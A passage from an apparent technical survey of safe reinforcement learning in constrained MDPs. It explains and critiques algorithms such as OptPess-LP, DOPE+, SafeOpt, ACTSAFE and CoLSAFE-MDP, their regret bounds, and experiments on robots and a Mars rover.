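1. For every state $s$, action $a$ and step $t$, count the visits $N$ so far. Compute the average reward $\hat r$, the average cost $\hat c$ and the observed frequency of each next state.
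2. Set the basic error margin to $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$, where $Z = \log(16 S^2 A T K/\delta)$ and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some margin is wrong.
3. Raise the cost estimate to $\hat c + (1 + ST)\,\beta$.
4. Raise the reward estimate to $\hat r + \big(1 + \tfrac{4T}{g}\big)(1 + ST)\,\beta$.
5. If the pessimistic cost estimate for $\pi_0$ is at or above the midpoint between $c_0$ and the budget, run $\pi_0$.
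6. Otherwise, run the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within budget.

The cost margin has to cover two kinds of error. The average cost may be off by up to $\beta$. Each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may also be off by up to $\beta$, and each of these errors can shift up to $T$ units of future cost, which adds $ST\beta$ to the margin. As long as the basic margins hold, the cost that the agent computes in its learned model is then never below the true cost, so every policy it runs is within budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this is true in all episodes at once.

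The reward bonus is $1 + 4T/g$ times the cost margin. This is the one-step formula with two changes. The reward lost by running $\pi_0$ is now at most $T$, since each step earns at most 1. The 2 becomes a 4 because the agent stops running $\pi_0$ once its pessimistic cost reaches the midpoint, which leaves half the gap for mixing. For episodes of 10 steps and a gap of 2, the bonus is 21 times the cost margin.

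The "LP" in the name stands for linear programme, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probabilities $q_t(s,a)$ that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. With $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ for the raised estimates and $\hat P$ for the observed frequencies, the agent solves

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,\bar r_t(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,\bar c_t(s,a) \le d,$$

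$$\sum_{a} q_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} \hat P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, q_t(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s', t,$$

starting from the known distribution of first states. The last line makes the probabilities agree from one step to the next. To recover a policy, the agent divides $q_t(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ at step $t$. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps there are 800 unknowns. OptCMDP also has to choose among plausible transitions, so it would need 16,000.

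Averaging the $q$'s of two policies gives the $q$ of choosing between them by coin toss. The mixture from the one-step argument is therefore always among the candidates. The agent doesn't have to construct it, and couldn't, because it doesn't know which policy is best.

### Where the regret comes from

To the earlier split of regret into missed opportunity and overrating, Liu and colleagues add a term for the episodes spent on $\pi_0$. With $\tilde J_r$ again for the optimistic reward estimate, the regret is

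$$\underbrace{\sum_{\text{on } \pi_0} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_0)\big)}_{\text{fallback}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{other}} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - \tilde J_r(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{missed opportunity}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{other}} \big(\tilde J_r(\pi_k) - J_r(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{overrating}}.$$

The fallback sum covers the episodes in which the agent runs $\pi_0$ because it can't yet verify that any other policy is safe. In each of these episodes, the agent overestimates the cost of $\pi_0$ by at least $g/2$. The overestimates shrink as the agent collects data, and over $n$ such episodes they add up to order $\sqrt{n}$, apart from smaller terms. So $n g/2$ can't exceed a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, which limits $n$ to order $1/g^2$ when the gap $g$ is below 1.

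The missed opportunity is never positive, thanks to the mixing argument. This is the step that needs the large bonus.

The bonus then comes back as overrating. The more the agent adds to its reward estimates, the more it overrates the policies it runs, and the longer it takes to give up on a mediocre one. Bonuses shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so a bonus 21 times as large can take 441 times as many visits to fall to the same level. Adding up the overrating gives the main term of the regret bound,

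$$\frac{T^3}{g}\sqrt{S^3 A K},$$

ignoring logarithms. OptPess-LP has no regret of safety in Amani and colleagues' sense, but only because the larger bonus has moved that loss into the overrating.

These margins are very wide for practical use. Suppose there are 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a gap of 2, $\delta = 1\%$ and one billion planned episodes. The agent repeats its starting policy $\pi_0$ until the cost margins along that policy's path add up to less than 1. This takes about 150 million episodes, even if $\pi_0$ passes through the same ten states every time.

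The algorithm also works if the agent knows only an upper limit on the cost of $\pi_0$. If it doesn't know one, it can first run $\pi_0$ until the estimated gap is at least three times the possible error. This gives an upper limit no higher than the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$, so the usable gap is at least half the true gap and the factor $1/g$ at most doubles.

### When the agent knows a safe cost but no safe policy

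OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, requires only a cost $c_0$ below the budget that some policy is known to achieve. They took the design from work on one-step problems, *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021), which points out that this is a weaker requirement than knowing a safe action. An agent with a safe action can run it repeatedly to find out how safe it is, but an agent that knows only that $c_0$ is achievable may not know how to achieve it.

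The algorithm estimates both reward and cost optimistically and puts all its pessimism into the budget, which it lowers by a margin $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. In each episode it maximises estimated reward minus a weight times estimated cost. The weight is proportional to $\lambda_k$, which it then updates:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \tilde J_c(\pi_k) + \epsilon_k - d\big).$$

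Here $\tilde J_c$ is the cost estimate, which is too low because it is optimistic. The margin makes $\lambda$ grow faster than the estimated costs alone would, which pushes later policies towards lower cost.

The size of the margin comes from the proof. Let $B = T^2\sqrt{S^3 A \log(K/\delta')}$, where $\delta'$ is a small fraction of $\delta$. Over $K$ episodes, the agent underestimates its costs by at most about $8B\sqrt{K}$ in total, while the margins add up to about $10B\sqrt{K}$. Summing the update rule over all the episodes gives

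$$\text{total violation} \;\le\; 8B\sqrt{K} \;+\; \lambda_{K+1} \;-\; 10B\sqrt{K} \;+\; \text{a constant}.$$

The part of $\lambda_{K+1}$ that grows with $K$ is at most about $8T^2\sqrt{K}$, which is small enough for the margins to cancel. The total violation is therefore bounded by a constant, however large $K$ is, but cautious episodes can still offset unsafe ones in this total.

Lowering the budget also reduces reward, and the same mixture can be used to bound the loss. An agent that ran the unknown safe policy with probability $\epsilon_k/g$ and the best policy otherwise would lower its cost by exactly $\epsilon_k$ and lose at most $T\epsilon_k/g$ in reward. For example, if the margin $\epsilon_k$ is 0.2, the gap $g$ is 2 and $T = 10$, the agent would run the safe policy in one episode in ten and lose at most 1 in reward per episode. Over all episodes, these losses add up to the same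 main term as for OptPess-LP, including the factor $1/g$.

The guarantee of bounded violations is weak here. At first the margin may exceed the gap, so that no policy meets the lowered budget, and the proof counts those early episodes as possible violations. With the same 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the margin takes more than 300 billion episodes to shrink to half the gap. In exchange, the agent can compute each policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, instead of solving the linear programme.

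### Tighter margins: DOPE and DOPE+

The reward bonus is a multiple of the cost margin, so a smaller margin also means a smaller bonus. Bura and colleagues used this in DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration).

Liu and colleagues allow the same error for every next-state probability, whether it is 0.5 or 0.001. But the observed frequency of a rare event varies little. After $N$ visits, the error in estimating a small probability $p$ is about $\sqrt{p/N}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/N}$. With 100 equally likely next states, the errors add up to $100\sqrt{0.01/N} = 10/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $100/\sqrt{N}$. If only two next states are possible, the sum is about $1.4/\sqrt{N}$ plus terms that vanish faster, however many states the problem has. Using these smaller errors replaces $\sqrt{S^3}$ with $S$ in the regret bound.

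DOPE is also optimistic in two ways. It adds a reward bonus, and it searches the plausible transition models for the one that gives the best result. It uses that favourable model to check the cost too, which is still safe because the cost margin at each step is wide enough to cover the difference between any two plausible models.

Bura and colleagues found that OptPess-LP stayed on its baseline policy in their experiments, much as one would expect from the 150 million episodes in the example above. They report a significant improvement over such earlier methods.

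*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the margin again with an algorithm called DOPE+. An error in the transition probabilities matters only if the possible next states differ in future cost. DOPE calculates its margin as if each error could shift the future cost by as much as $T$ units, whereas DOPE+ uses the variance of the future cost.

The gain comes from bounding the sum of the variances over an episode. An episode's total cost lies between 0 and $T$, so its variance is at most of order $T^2$, and the variances of the $T$ steps can't add up to more than that order. Yu and colleagues prove that the sum is at most $2T^2$. If each step were bounded separately, its variance could be of order $T^2$, for a total of order $T^3$. The tighter bound reduces both the typical error per episode and the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$.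 Yu and colleagues also found and repaired a small flaw in DOPE, whose margin can grow as data come in, although the proof requires that it never increase.

The table compares the main terms of the three bounds. The last row is a lower bound for problems with no constraint. It also applies here because the costs might all be zero. The right-hand column is computed with $S = 20$, $T = 10$ and $g = 2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

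| Algorithm | Main term of regret | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $T^3 \sqrt{S^3 A K}\,/\,g$ | 316 |
| DOPE | $T^3 S\sqrt{A K}\,/\,g$ | 71 |
| DOPE+ | $T^{2.5} S\sqrt{A K}\,/\,g$ | 22 |
| Lower bound without a constraint | $T^{1.5}\sqrt{S A K}$ | 1 |

Yu and colleagues point out that if the gap is a fixed fraction of the episode length, DOPE+'s bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only $\sqrt{S}$, up to a constant. The ratio of the two bounds also includes a factor of $T/g$, which is constant in that case but grows if the gap shrinks relative to the episode length.

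Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified version of Zheng and Ratliff's three-state test problem. Over 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, with five random seeds, neither algorithm violated the constraint and DOPE+ had lower regret. However, one term in the margin used in the proof for DOPE+ is more than $10{,}000\,T^2S^2$ divided by the number of visits. With 3 states and 30 steps, that is still about 400 per step at the end of the run, although no step can cost more than 1. The experiment presumably used much smaller constants. If so, the theorem doesn't explain the absence of violations, which is an experimental result for those smaller margins.

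### Too many states for a linear programme

All of these linear programmes grow with the number of states, so they are impractical for a robot with millions of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit for *linear* CMDPs, where the rewards, costs and transitions are weighted sums of $n$ known features of each state and action. The agent learns the weights instead of keeping a separate count for each state.

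The algorithm chooses actions at random, favouring those with a high score. The score combines an optimistic estimate of future reward with a pessimistic estimate of future safety, weighted by $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious. The agent finds a suitable $\lambda$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval it searches. The best earlier method for linear CMDPs allowed constraint violations and needed computing time of order $K^T$, which is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps.

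Kitamura and colleagues use the same mixing argument. In their one-step version, the reward bonus is $1 + 2b/g$ times the cost margin, where $b$ bounds the size of the unknown weights. The agent runs the known safe policy only while its error margin for that policy's safety exceeds half the gap, and they prove that the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with $K$. The main term of the regret is of order $n^{2.5}T^4\sqrt{K}/g$, so regret still grows as the gap shrinks.

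### Can the agent avoid the factor?

Every algorithm in this section has a regret bound that multiplies $\sqrt{K}$ by $1/g$, and Kitamura and colleagues listed whether this factor is necessary as an open question. The earlier lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues did not rule out that a small gap adds regret only once, at the start.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that this depends on which gap is small. The agent may know a policy with a small gap $g$ while another policy has a much larger one. A robot with a budget of 3 collisions might start with a demonstration that averages 2.9, although it could avoid collisions altogether by standing still. Call the largest gap that any policy achieves $G$. Leaving out the numbers of states, actions and steps, Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS has regret of order

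$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{G} + \frac{1}{gG}.$$

For $g = 0.01$, $G = 0.1$ and a million episodes, this is 11,000. A bound of $\sqrt{K}/g$ would give 100,000.

MA-OPS spends its first episodes searching for a safer baseline, ignoring reward. It uses optimistic cost estimates to find the policy that might have the largest gap, then checks that policy with pessimistic estimates. If the policy might be over budget, the agent chooses randomly between it and the known policy, with the odds set so that even the pessimistic expected cost is within budget. The search ends when the agent has a policy whose guaranteed gap is at least half the largest gap that still seems possible.

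The agent then tries to maximize reward, with the new policy as its baseline. It again picks policies using optimistic cost estimates and mixes in the baseline when necessary. In OptPess-LP, the mixture exists only in the proof, and a large bonus makes up for it. Here the agent actually chooses at random between the two policies, so it needs no inflated bonus, but it loses reward whenever it uses the baseline.

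Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within budget in every episode can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. To see where the term $\sqrt{K}/G$ comes from, suppose a rewarding option has a cost that is either exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt{K}$ above it. An agent can't reliably tell the two cases apart even after $K$ trials, so to be safe it has to act as if the option were over the limit. With 10,000 episodes and $G = 0.1$, the excess is 0.01, and the agent has to use safer options that earn less in about 900 episodes (9%), even if the rewarding option is within the limit.

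The term $1/(gG)$ comes from a case with two options, one with a gap of $G$ and the other over budget, where the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent can give them a combined share of only about $g/G$ without risking a violation. Each trial yields information in proportion to $G^2$, so an episode yields about $gG$, and the agent needs about $1/(gG)$ episodes to find out which option is safe. With $g = 0.01$ and $G = 0.1$, that is 1,000 episodes.

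A small $g$ therefore adds regret only once, while a small $G$ multiplies it for as long as the agent learns. Zuo and Stradi state their results for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm also covers fixed rewards, which are a special case. The argument for $\sqrt{K}/G$ seems to apply to fixed rewards too, since its two cases differ only in the cost of one option.

Costs can't be negative, so $G$ is never larger than the budget. A strict budget therefore requires a large reward bonus whatever the baseline. If the budget is 0.1 and episodes last 10 steps, OptPess-LP needs a reward bonus at least 401 times its cost margin, even if its baseline policy incurs no cost. If the budget is zero, no policy is strictly safe and no finite bonus satisfies the formula.

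## Why can an agent that seeks only reward fail to find better safe policies?

A large reward bonus makes an unfamiliar policy look attractive, but the agent can act on that bonus only if it is allowed to run the policy at least some of the time. Otherwise, the data needed to show that the policy is safe must come from another source.

Suppose an agent has three policies and must run one of them for the whole of each episode.

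| Policy | Reward | Known to be safe? | What the agent learns by running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Yes | Nothing new |
| B | At most 0.3 | Yes | Whether C is safe |
| C | Possibly 1 | Not yet | (Not allowed) |

Under the optimistic-pessimistic rule, C is outside the safe set because its pessimistic cost estimate is over budget. Of the other two, A has the higher optimistic reward estimate, so the agent runs A. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same choice in every later episode and keeps running A. If C is safe and earns a reward of 1 per episode, the agent misses out on a total reward of 500 over a thousand episodes.

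The agent would give up little reward to learn about C. If B earns 0.3 and ten runs of it are enough, the agent loses 2 in total, which it would recover in four episodes of running C. Even if C had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being safe and earning 1, the expected gain over a thousand episodes would be about 5.

In the first three-policy example, optimism worked because the informative policy might also have earned the most. Here B earns less than A under every plausible model, so optimism about reward does not lead the agent to run B.

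### SafeOpt

The argument goes back to Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, is for one-step problems such as choosing the settings of an electrical stimulator for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each setting $x$ has an unknown score $f(x)$, and the algorithm must never try a setting that scores below a threshold $h$, so $f$ measures both reward and safety.

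SafeOpt assumes that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between settings. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the error bounds for a safe setting $x$, then another setting $x'$ at distance $D$ from it is also safe if

$$\ell(x) - L\,D \ge h.$$

SafeOpt looks for two kinds of settings within the safe set. *Maximisers* could still be the best, and *expanders* could prove a new setting safe if they scored as high as their upper bound. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting from the two groups. An expander can therefore be worth trying even if its score is certainly too low to be the best.

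Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and $L$ is 1. A familiar setting scores 0.5, a setting at the edge of the safe set scores 0.3, and the next setting is 0.05 beyond the edge. To prove that next setting safe, the agent needs a lower bound of at least 0.25 at the edge, so its error there can be at most 0.05. An agent that seeks only reward may try the edge a few times, but it stops once the upper bound there drops below 0.5, which rules out the edge as the best setting. The error is then still almost 0.2. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, the agent stops after about a sixteenth of the trials it would need to prove the next setting safe.

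Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB, which applies the optimistic-pessimistic rule to their problem by picking the setting with the highest upper bound from the same kind of safe set. They drew 100 random functions on a grid of 2,500 points and, for each function, ran both algorithms for 100 trials from each of 100 safe starting points. SafeOpt found better settings on average. In some runs, SAFE-UCB neglected low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set and got "stuck at a local optimum".

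The difference was smaller on real data. When the algorithms had to recommend films without suggesting any that the user disliked, SafeOpt reached only slightly more films than SAFE-UCB. On recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal injuries, both explored a large part of the settings they could safely reach, so an agent that seeks only reward doesn't always get stuck.

With high probability, SafeOpt stays safe and gets within a chosen error of the best setting it can reach through a chain of safe ones. It can't find a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

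*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes later versions of SafeOpt, which use separate functions for reward and safety, as in the example with A, B and C. Settings at the edge of the safe set may still have low rewards in these versions, but they don't have to.

### Why a large bonus can still be enough

Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithm OptPess-LP approaches the best safe policy using only a scaled-up reward bonus. Their result doesn't contradict the example, because they limit the expected cost of an episode and let the agent choose its policy at random.

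With the numbers from the earlier bandit example (a budget of 0.2, a cost of 0.1 for A and of up to 1 for C), the agent can run C in one episode out of nine and A in the rest. The optimistic reward estimate for this mixture is about 0.56, higher than A's 0.5. The agent learns C's cost by running it, so it never needs B. In this case, random mixing is enough, even with an ordinary bonus.

The size of the bonus matters if A uses the whole budget. Then only B, which we can suppose has a cost of 0.1, leaves room for C. If the agent chooses C in one episode out of nine and B in the others, the optimistic estimate for this mixture is about 0.38, so the agent still prefers A. It would prefer the mixture only if it estimated C's reward at more than 2.1, although C can't earn more than 1. OptPess-LP can make such an estimate because it doesn't cap its inflated rewards. The original optimistic-pessimistic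 rule can't, because it uses the highest return under any plausible model.

The constraint limits expected cost averaged over the coin flips, so when the coin selects C, the agent can run a policy whose own expected cost may be five times the budget. That may be acceptable for an advertising budget, but if every step has to be safe, the agent can't run C even once in a thousand episodes.

### Blending actions instead of tossing a coin

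A scaled-up bonus is sometimes enough even when every step has to be safe and the agent can't randomise. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for problems where the agent can blend any action with a known safe one. Costs are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, so a blend that takes 10% of its features from an unfamiliar action also takes on 10% of that action's cost. The agent can gradually increase the unfamiliar action's share of the blend without ever taking that action at full strength.

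The calculation is the same as for the coin toss. If the safe action has zero cost, the gap equals the limit per step, $\tau$, and the agent adds an extra reward bonus of $2T/\tau$ times the error margin on cost.

Some actions can't be blended safely. A car merging at an intersection can slow down and let another car pass, or accelerate and go first, but an action in between may cause a crash. For such problems, Roknilamouki and colleagues add an initial phase in which the agent ignores reward and picks random actions close to the safe one.

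The stated reason for the initial phase is that the proof requires a small change in the estimated costs to cause only a small change in the estimated value of a state. Suppose the possible speeds are 0 to 1/3 and 2/3 to 1, and faster is better. If the estimated safe limit drops from 0.67 to 0.66, the best permitted speed drops from 0.67 to 0.33. The initial phase makes the cost estimates accurate enough to prevent such jumps.

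However, the initial phase also frees the agent from the trap in the example. By its end, the agent can prove that every action whose cost is below the limit by a certain margin is safe, regardless of reward. Actions with costs closer to the limit must still allow some blending. In a simulated merging task, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes when the initial phase lasted 2,000 episodes, and the agent never broke the safety constraint at any phase length tested.

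A large enough reward bonus is therefore sufficient if the agent can mix every unproven choice with a safe one, either by picking between them at random or by blending them. If it can't mix them, it needs a reason besides the bonus to run a policy like B.

### ACTSAFE: expansion first, reward second

ACTSAFE, which As and colleagues designed for robots with continuous states and actions, makes expansion a separate goal. They cite SafeOpt for the claim that optimism about reward doesn't provide expansion. Like OptPess-LP, ACTSAFE limits the expected cost per episode, but in the theory its policies choose a single action in each state, so the agent can't choose randomly between two policies.

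In the theoretical version, the agent starts with a set of policies that it knows to be safe. Let $P_n(\pi')$ be the pessimistic cost estimate of a policy $\pi'$ in the set after $n$ episodes. The agent adds a new policy $\pi$ if

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ limits how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their actions at step $t$, then

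$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c \Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}\} + T\,C_{\max} \min\{L_f \Delta_t/\sigma_w,\, 1\}\Big].$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. The first term covers the immediate difference in cost. The second covers the rest of the episode, which may have a higher cost because a different action can lead to a different state.

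This test is very strict. In episodes of 10 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, noise of 0.1, and $L_c = L_f = 1$, $D$ is already 1.01 if the actions differ by 0.001 at every step. If they differ by 0.01, $D$ is 10.1, more than the maximum episode cost of 10. To reach policies further from those it already has, the agent must lower its pessimistic cost estimates for the ones it has, because data can change only that part of the test.

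ACTSAFE's first phase therefore ignores the task. In each episode, the agent runs the safe policy that might take it through the most uncertainty:

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_n(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \rVert\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the safe set. The agent is still optimistic, but about how much it will learn: it assumes the plausible dynamics that lead to the least familiar states. In the example, A has no uncertainty left, so the agent runs B.

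After a fixed number of episodes, $n^*$, the agent enters the second phase and applies the optimistic-pessimistic rule to the task reward, using the larger safe set.

### What the theorem guarantees

For dynamics that a Gaussian process can model with calibrated bounds, As and colleagues prove that every policy the agent runs is within budget, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first phase is long enough if

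$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\, \beta_{n^*}^4} \;\ge\; \text{constant} \times \frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\gamma_{n}$ measures how much $n$ episodes could reveal about the dynamics. The final policy then earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that the agent could reach in $H$ rounds of expansion if it knew every cost to within $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the growth of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of an episode takes 64 times as many.

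The final policy in the theorem is not an optimistic choice. It maximises the worst-case return,

$$\tilde\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_r(\pi, f).$$

The reason is easiest to see in the proof. Let $\pi^*$ be the best reachable policy. After the first phase, the agent's estimates of its return are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$J_r(\tilde\pi, f^*) \;\ge\; \min_f J_r(\tilde\pi, f) \;\ge\; \min_f J_r(\pi^*, f) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*, f^*) - \varepsilon.$$

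The argument requires accurate estimates only for $\pi^*$. The safe set may also contain policies near its edge that the agent has estimated poorly, and an optimistic agent could choose one of them because it overestimates that policy's reward. Once learning has ended, the agent could no longer correct the mistake, as in offline learning.

In practice, ACTSAFE keeps learning in its second phase and stays optimistic about reward, so the theorem doesn't cover that phase. The theorem also doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses while it ignores the task. Wendl and colleagues object to splitting learning into two phases. The theorem shows that a separate expansion phase is enough, but it doesn't show that an agent without one must fail.

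### ACTSAFE with Gaussian processes

As and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pendulum and on a pole attached to a cart. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan a swing-up. The pendulum's angular speed was not allowed to exceed 6, with a budget of zero for violations. The cart had to stay within 0.5 of the centre, with a budget of 0.75 for the total distance beyond that limit.

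ACTSAFE incurred no cost during exploration. A version without pessimism, which planned with only the mean prediction, broke the constraints, as did OPAX, which seeks uncertainty without regard to safety. ACTSAFE's final reward was lower than either's, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

The pendulum's budget is zero, which rules out both the coin toss and the expansion step in the theorem, because both need some slack. The practical version of ACTSAFE drops the distance $D$ and admits any policy whose own pessimistic cost estimate is within budget. If the pendulum stays below a speed of 6 even in the worst simulation, that estimate is zero and the policy is admitted. The agent can therefore move on to new policies even with a zero budget, if its model is good enough to predict their worst case.

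The worst case here was only the worst of a batch of simulated trajectories with randomly drawn errors, so it may be lower than the true maximum, as with LAMBDA's five models.

### ACTSAFE with images

For camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of the recurrent state-space models described earlier. Like SOOPER's, their pessimistic cost estimate is the predicted cost plus a multiple of the uncertainty, which here is the disagreement between the models. The multiple is tuned, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be high enough. They used the log-barrier method from CERL as the solver.

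A neural network with random weights can't predict which policies are safe. All the algorithms in these tests therefore began with 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the 5 million training steps) in which the agent collected data without any penalty for being unsafe. A company could do this on a padded test track, but not with a robot that has to be safe from its first step.

On Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot and the usual cost budget of 25, ACTSAFE had far lower costs during learning than LAMBDA, but slightly lower returns. It also had lower costs and higher returns than the version of SafeDreamer that uses a Lagrange multiplier. Results with the four-legged Doggo robot were similar, except that all the algorithms failed to learn the box-pushing task.

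We can learn little about the expansion phase from these results, because ACTSAFE also uses a different solver from LAMBDA. When As and colleagues replaced ACTSAFE's log-barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, the agent went over budget during learning, even with the same initial data. The solver therefore explains at least part of the improvement in safety. CERL, which has the same solver as ACTSAFE but no expansion phase, had already stayed within budget on similar tasks.

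In another experiment, As and colleagues replaced the unconstrained initial period with 300,000 steps in a simulator, then changed the motor gearing and the floor damping. Without both the log-barrier and pessimism, the agent didn't always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward here too.

### When reward is rare

The expansion phase should help most when reward gives the agent little guidance. As and colleagues made three Safety Gym tasks harder by removing most of the reward for partial progress. In the button task, for example, the robot earned nothing until it was almost at the button. ACTSAFE did much better on all three tasks than a greedy agent that collected data only to pursue the task reward. ACTSAFE broke the constraint once, in the goal-reaching task.

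The most relevant test used a cart and pole with a penalty for large actions and a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart near the centre. The cart also had to stay within a certain distance of the centre. As and colleagues compared four ways to explore:

| Way to explore | Result |
|---|---|
| Random actions | No useful policy |
| Task reward only | No useful policy |
| Task reward plus an exploration bonus | A useful policy |
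| Model uncertainty first, then task reward (ACTSAFE) | The best policy |

The argument about SafeOpt suggests why an exploration bonus helped, but not as much as a separate exploration phase. An agent with a bonus visits an unrewarding place only while the bonus makes up for the lost reward, so it may stop before it has learned enough about safety. ACTSAFE's first phase has no task reward, so lost reward can't make the agent stop early.

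But the experiment doesn't prove that a larger safe set caused the difference. Rare rewards are hard to find even without a safety constraint, so ACTSAFE may simply have been better at finding them. A more direct test would use a task with frequent rewards in which the agent has to try low-reward policies before it can show that a better one is safe. It would also measure how many policies enter the safe set.

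The constraint may even have helped ACTSAFE. OPAX, which could move the cart anywhere, didn't explore well enough in 1 million steps, the length of ACTSAFE's first phase. It needed 1.25 million steps to find an optimal policy, and it broke the constraint along the way. According to As and colleagues, the constraint kept ACTSAFE in a smaller region, where it found the reward sooner.

### A cheaper two-phase method

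Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so updates become slow as data accumulate. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) keeps the two phases but replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. Its example is a Mars rover that has to decide where to drive with little computing power.

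The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates the safety of a grid cell from measurements within a fixed distance of it. For each cell it stores a few running totals, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells. An update therefore takes the same time no matter how long the rover has been driving.

More measurements shrink only part of the error bound. If safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the average covers a radius $\lambda$, the bound never drops below $L\lambda$, because the true safety of neighbouring cells may differ by that much. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 cells, the bound is about 0.14 after 10 nearby measurements and 0.10 after 100, and it cannot fall below 0.08.

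In the first phase, the rover looks for cells it knows are safe that border cells that might be safe. It drives to the most uncertain of these known safe cells by the shortest safe route. The rover adds a new cell to the safe set only if it can safely reach the cell and get back. SafeOpt doesn't have to check this because it can try its settings in any order. The phase ends when uncertainty is low enough throughout the safe set. In the second phase, the rover stays within that set and is optimistic about reward.

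Murali and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe cell, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. But they assume more about the environment than ACTSAFE does. There are finitely many states, and the rover is given $L$, an initial set of safe cells, and the exact result of each action. Only reward and safety are unknown, as in Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL.

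The guarantee on reward is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the final policy is within $200\bar\beta$ of the optimum, where $\bar\beta$ is the error bound at which exploration stops. If $\bar\beta = 0.1$ and rewards are between 0 and 1, the loss could be as much as 20 out of a possible 100. The limit on the length of the first phase is also loose. It is about 1.5 million steps on the grid of 400 cells, if no two cells are further apart than opposite corners.

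In simulations on such a grid, CoLSAFE-MDP achieved about the same reward as SNO-MDP, an older two-phase method that uses Gaussian processes. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more steps but much less computing time, and neither method broke the safety constraint.

Murali and colleagues then used terrain data from Mars on a 40 × 40 grid. They counted slopes steeper than 29° as unsafe, which ruled out about a sixth of the grid.

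| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Reported number of safe cells found | 1,979 | 674 |

The last row can't be a correct count of different cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells, and about 1,330 of them are safe. The claim that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe cells is therefore unreliable.

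The comparison also depends on when SNO-MDP stops exploring. Murali and colleagues used a version that stops expanding the safe set early if the best policy it has found leads back into the set's interior. This saves time when the remaining cells aren't useful. But the decision is based on reward, so the agent may stop before it reaches a better region, which could explain some of the difference in reward on the Martian terrain.

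## Can one objective seek reward and widen the safe set at the same time?

Wendl and colleagues object that ACTSAFE's first phase uses computing time and real episodes on a policy unrelated to the task, and that ACTSAFE's guarantee doesn't limit the reward lost during learning. Suppose the best safe policy earns 10 per episode, and an agent earns nothing for 500 episodes and 10 in every episode after that. The agent's final policy earns as much as the best safe policy, so its *simple regret* is zero, but the agent's regret over all of learning is 5,000.

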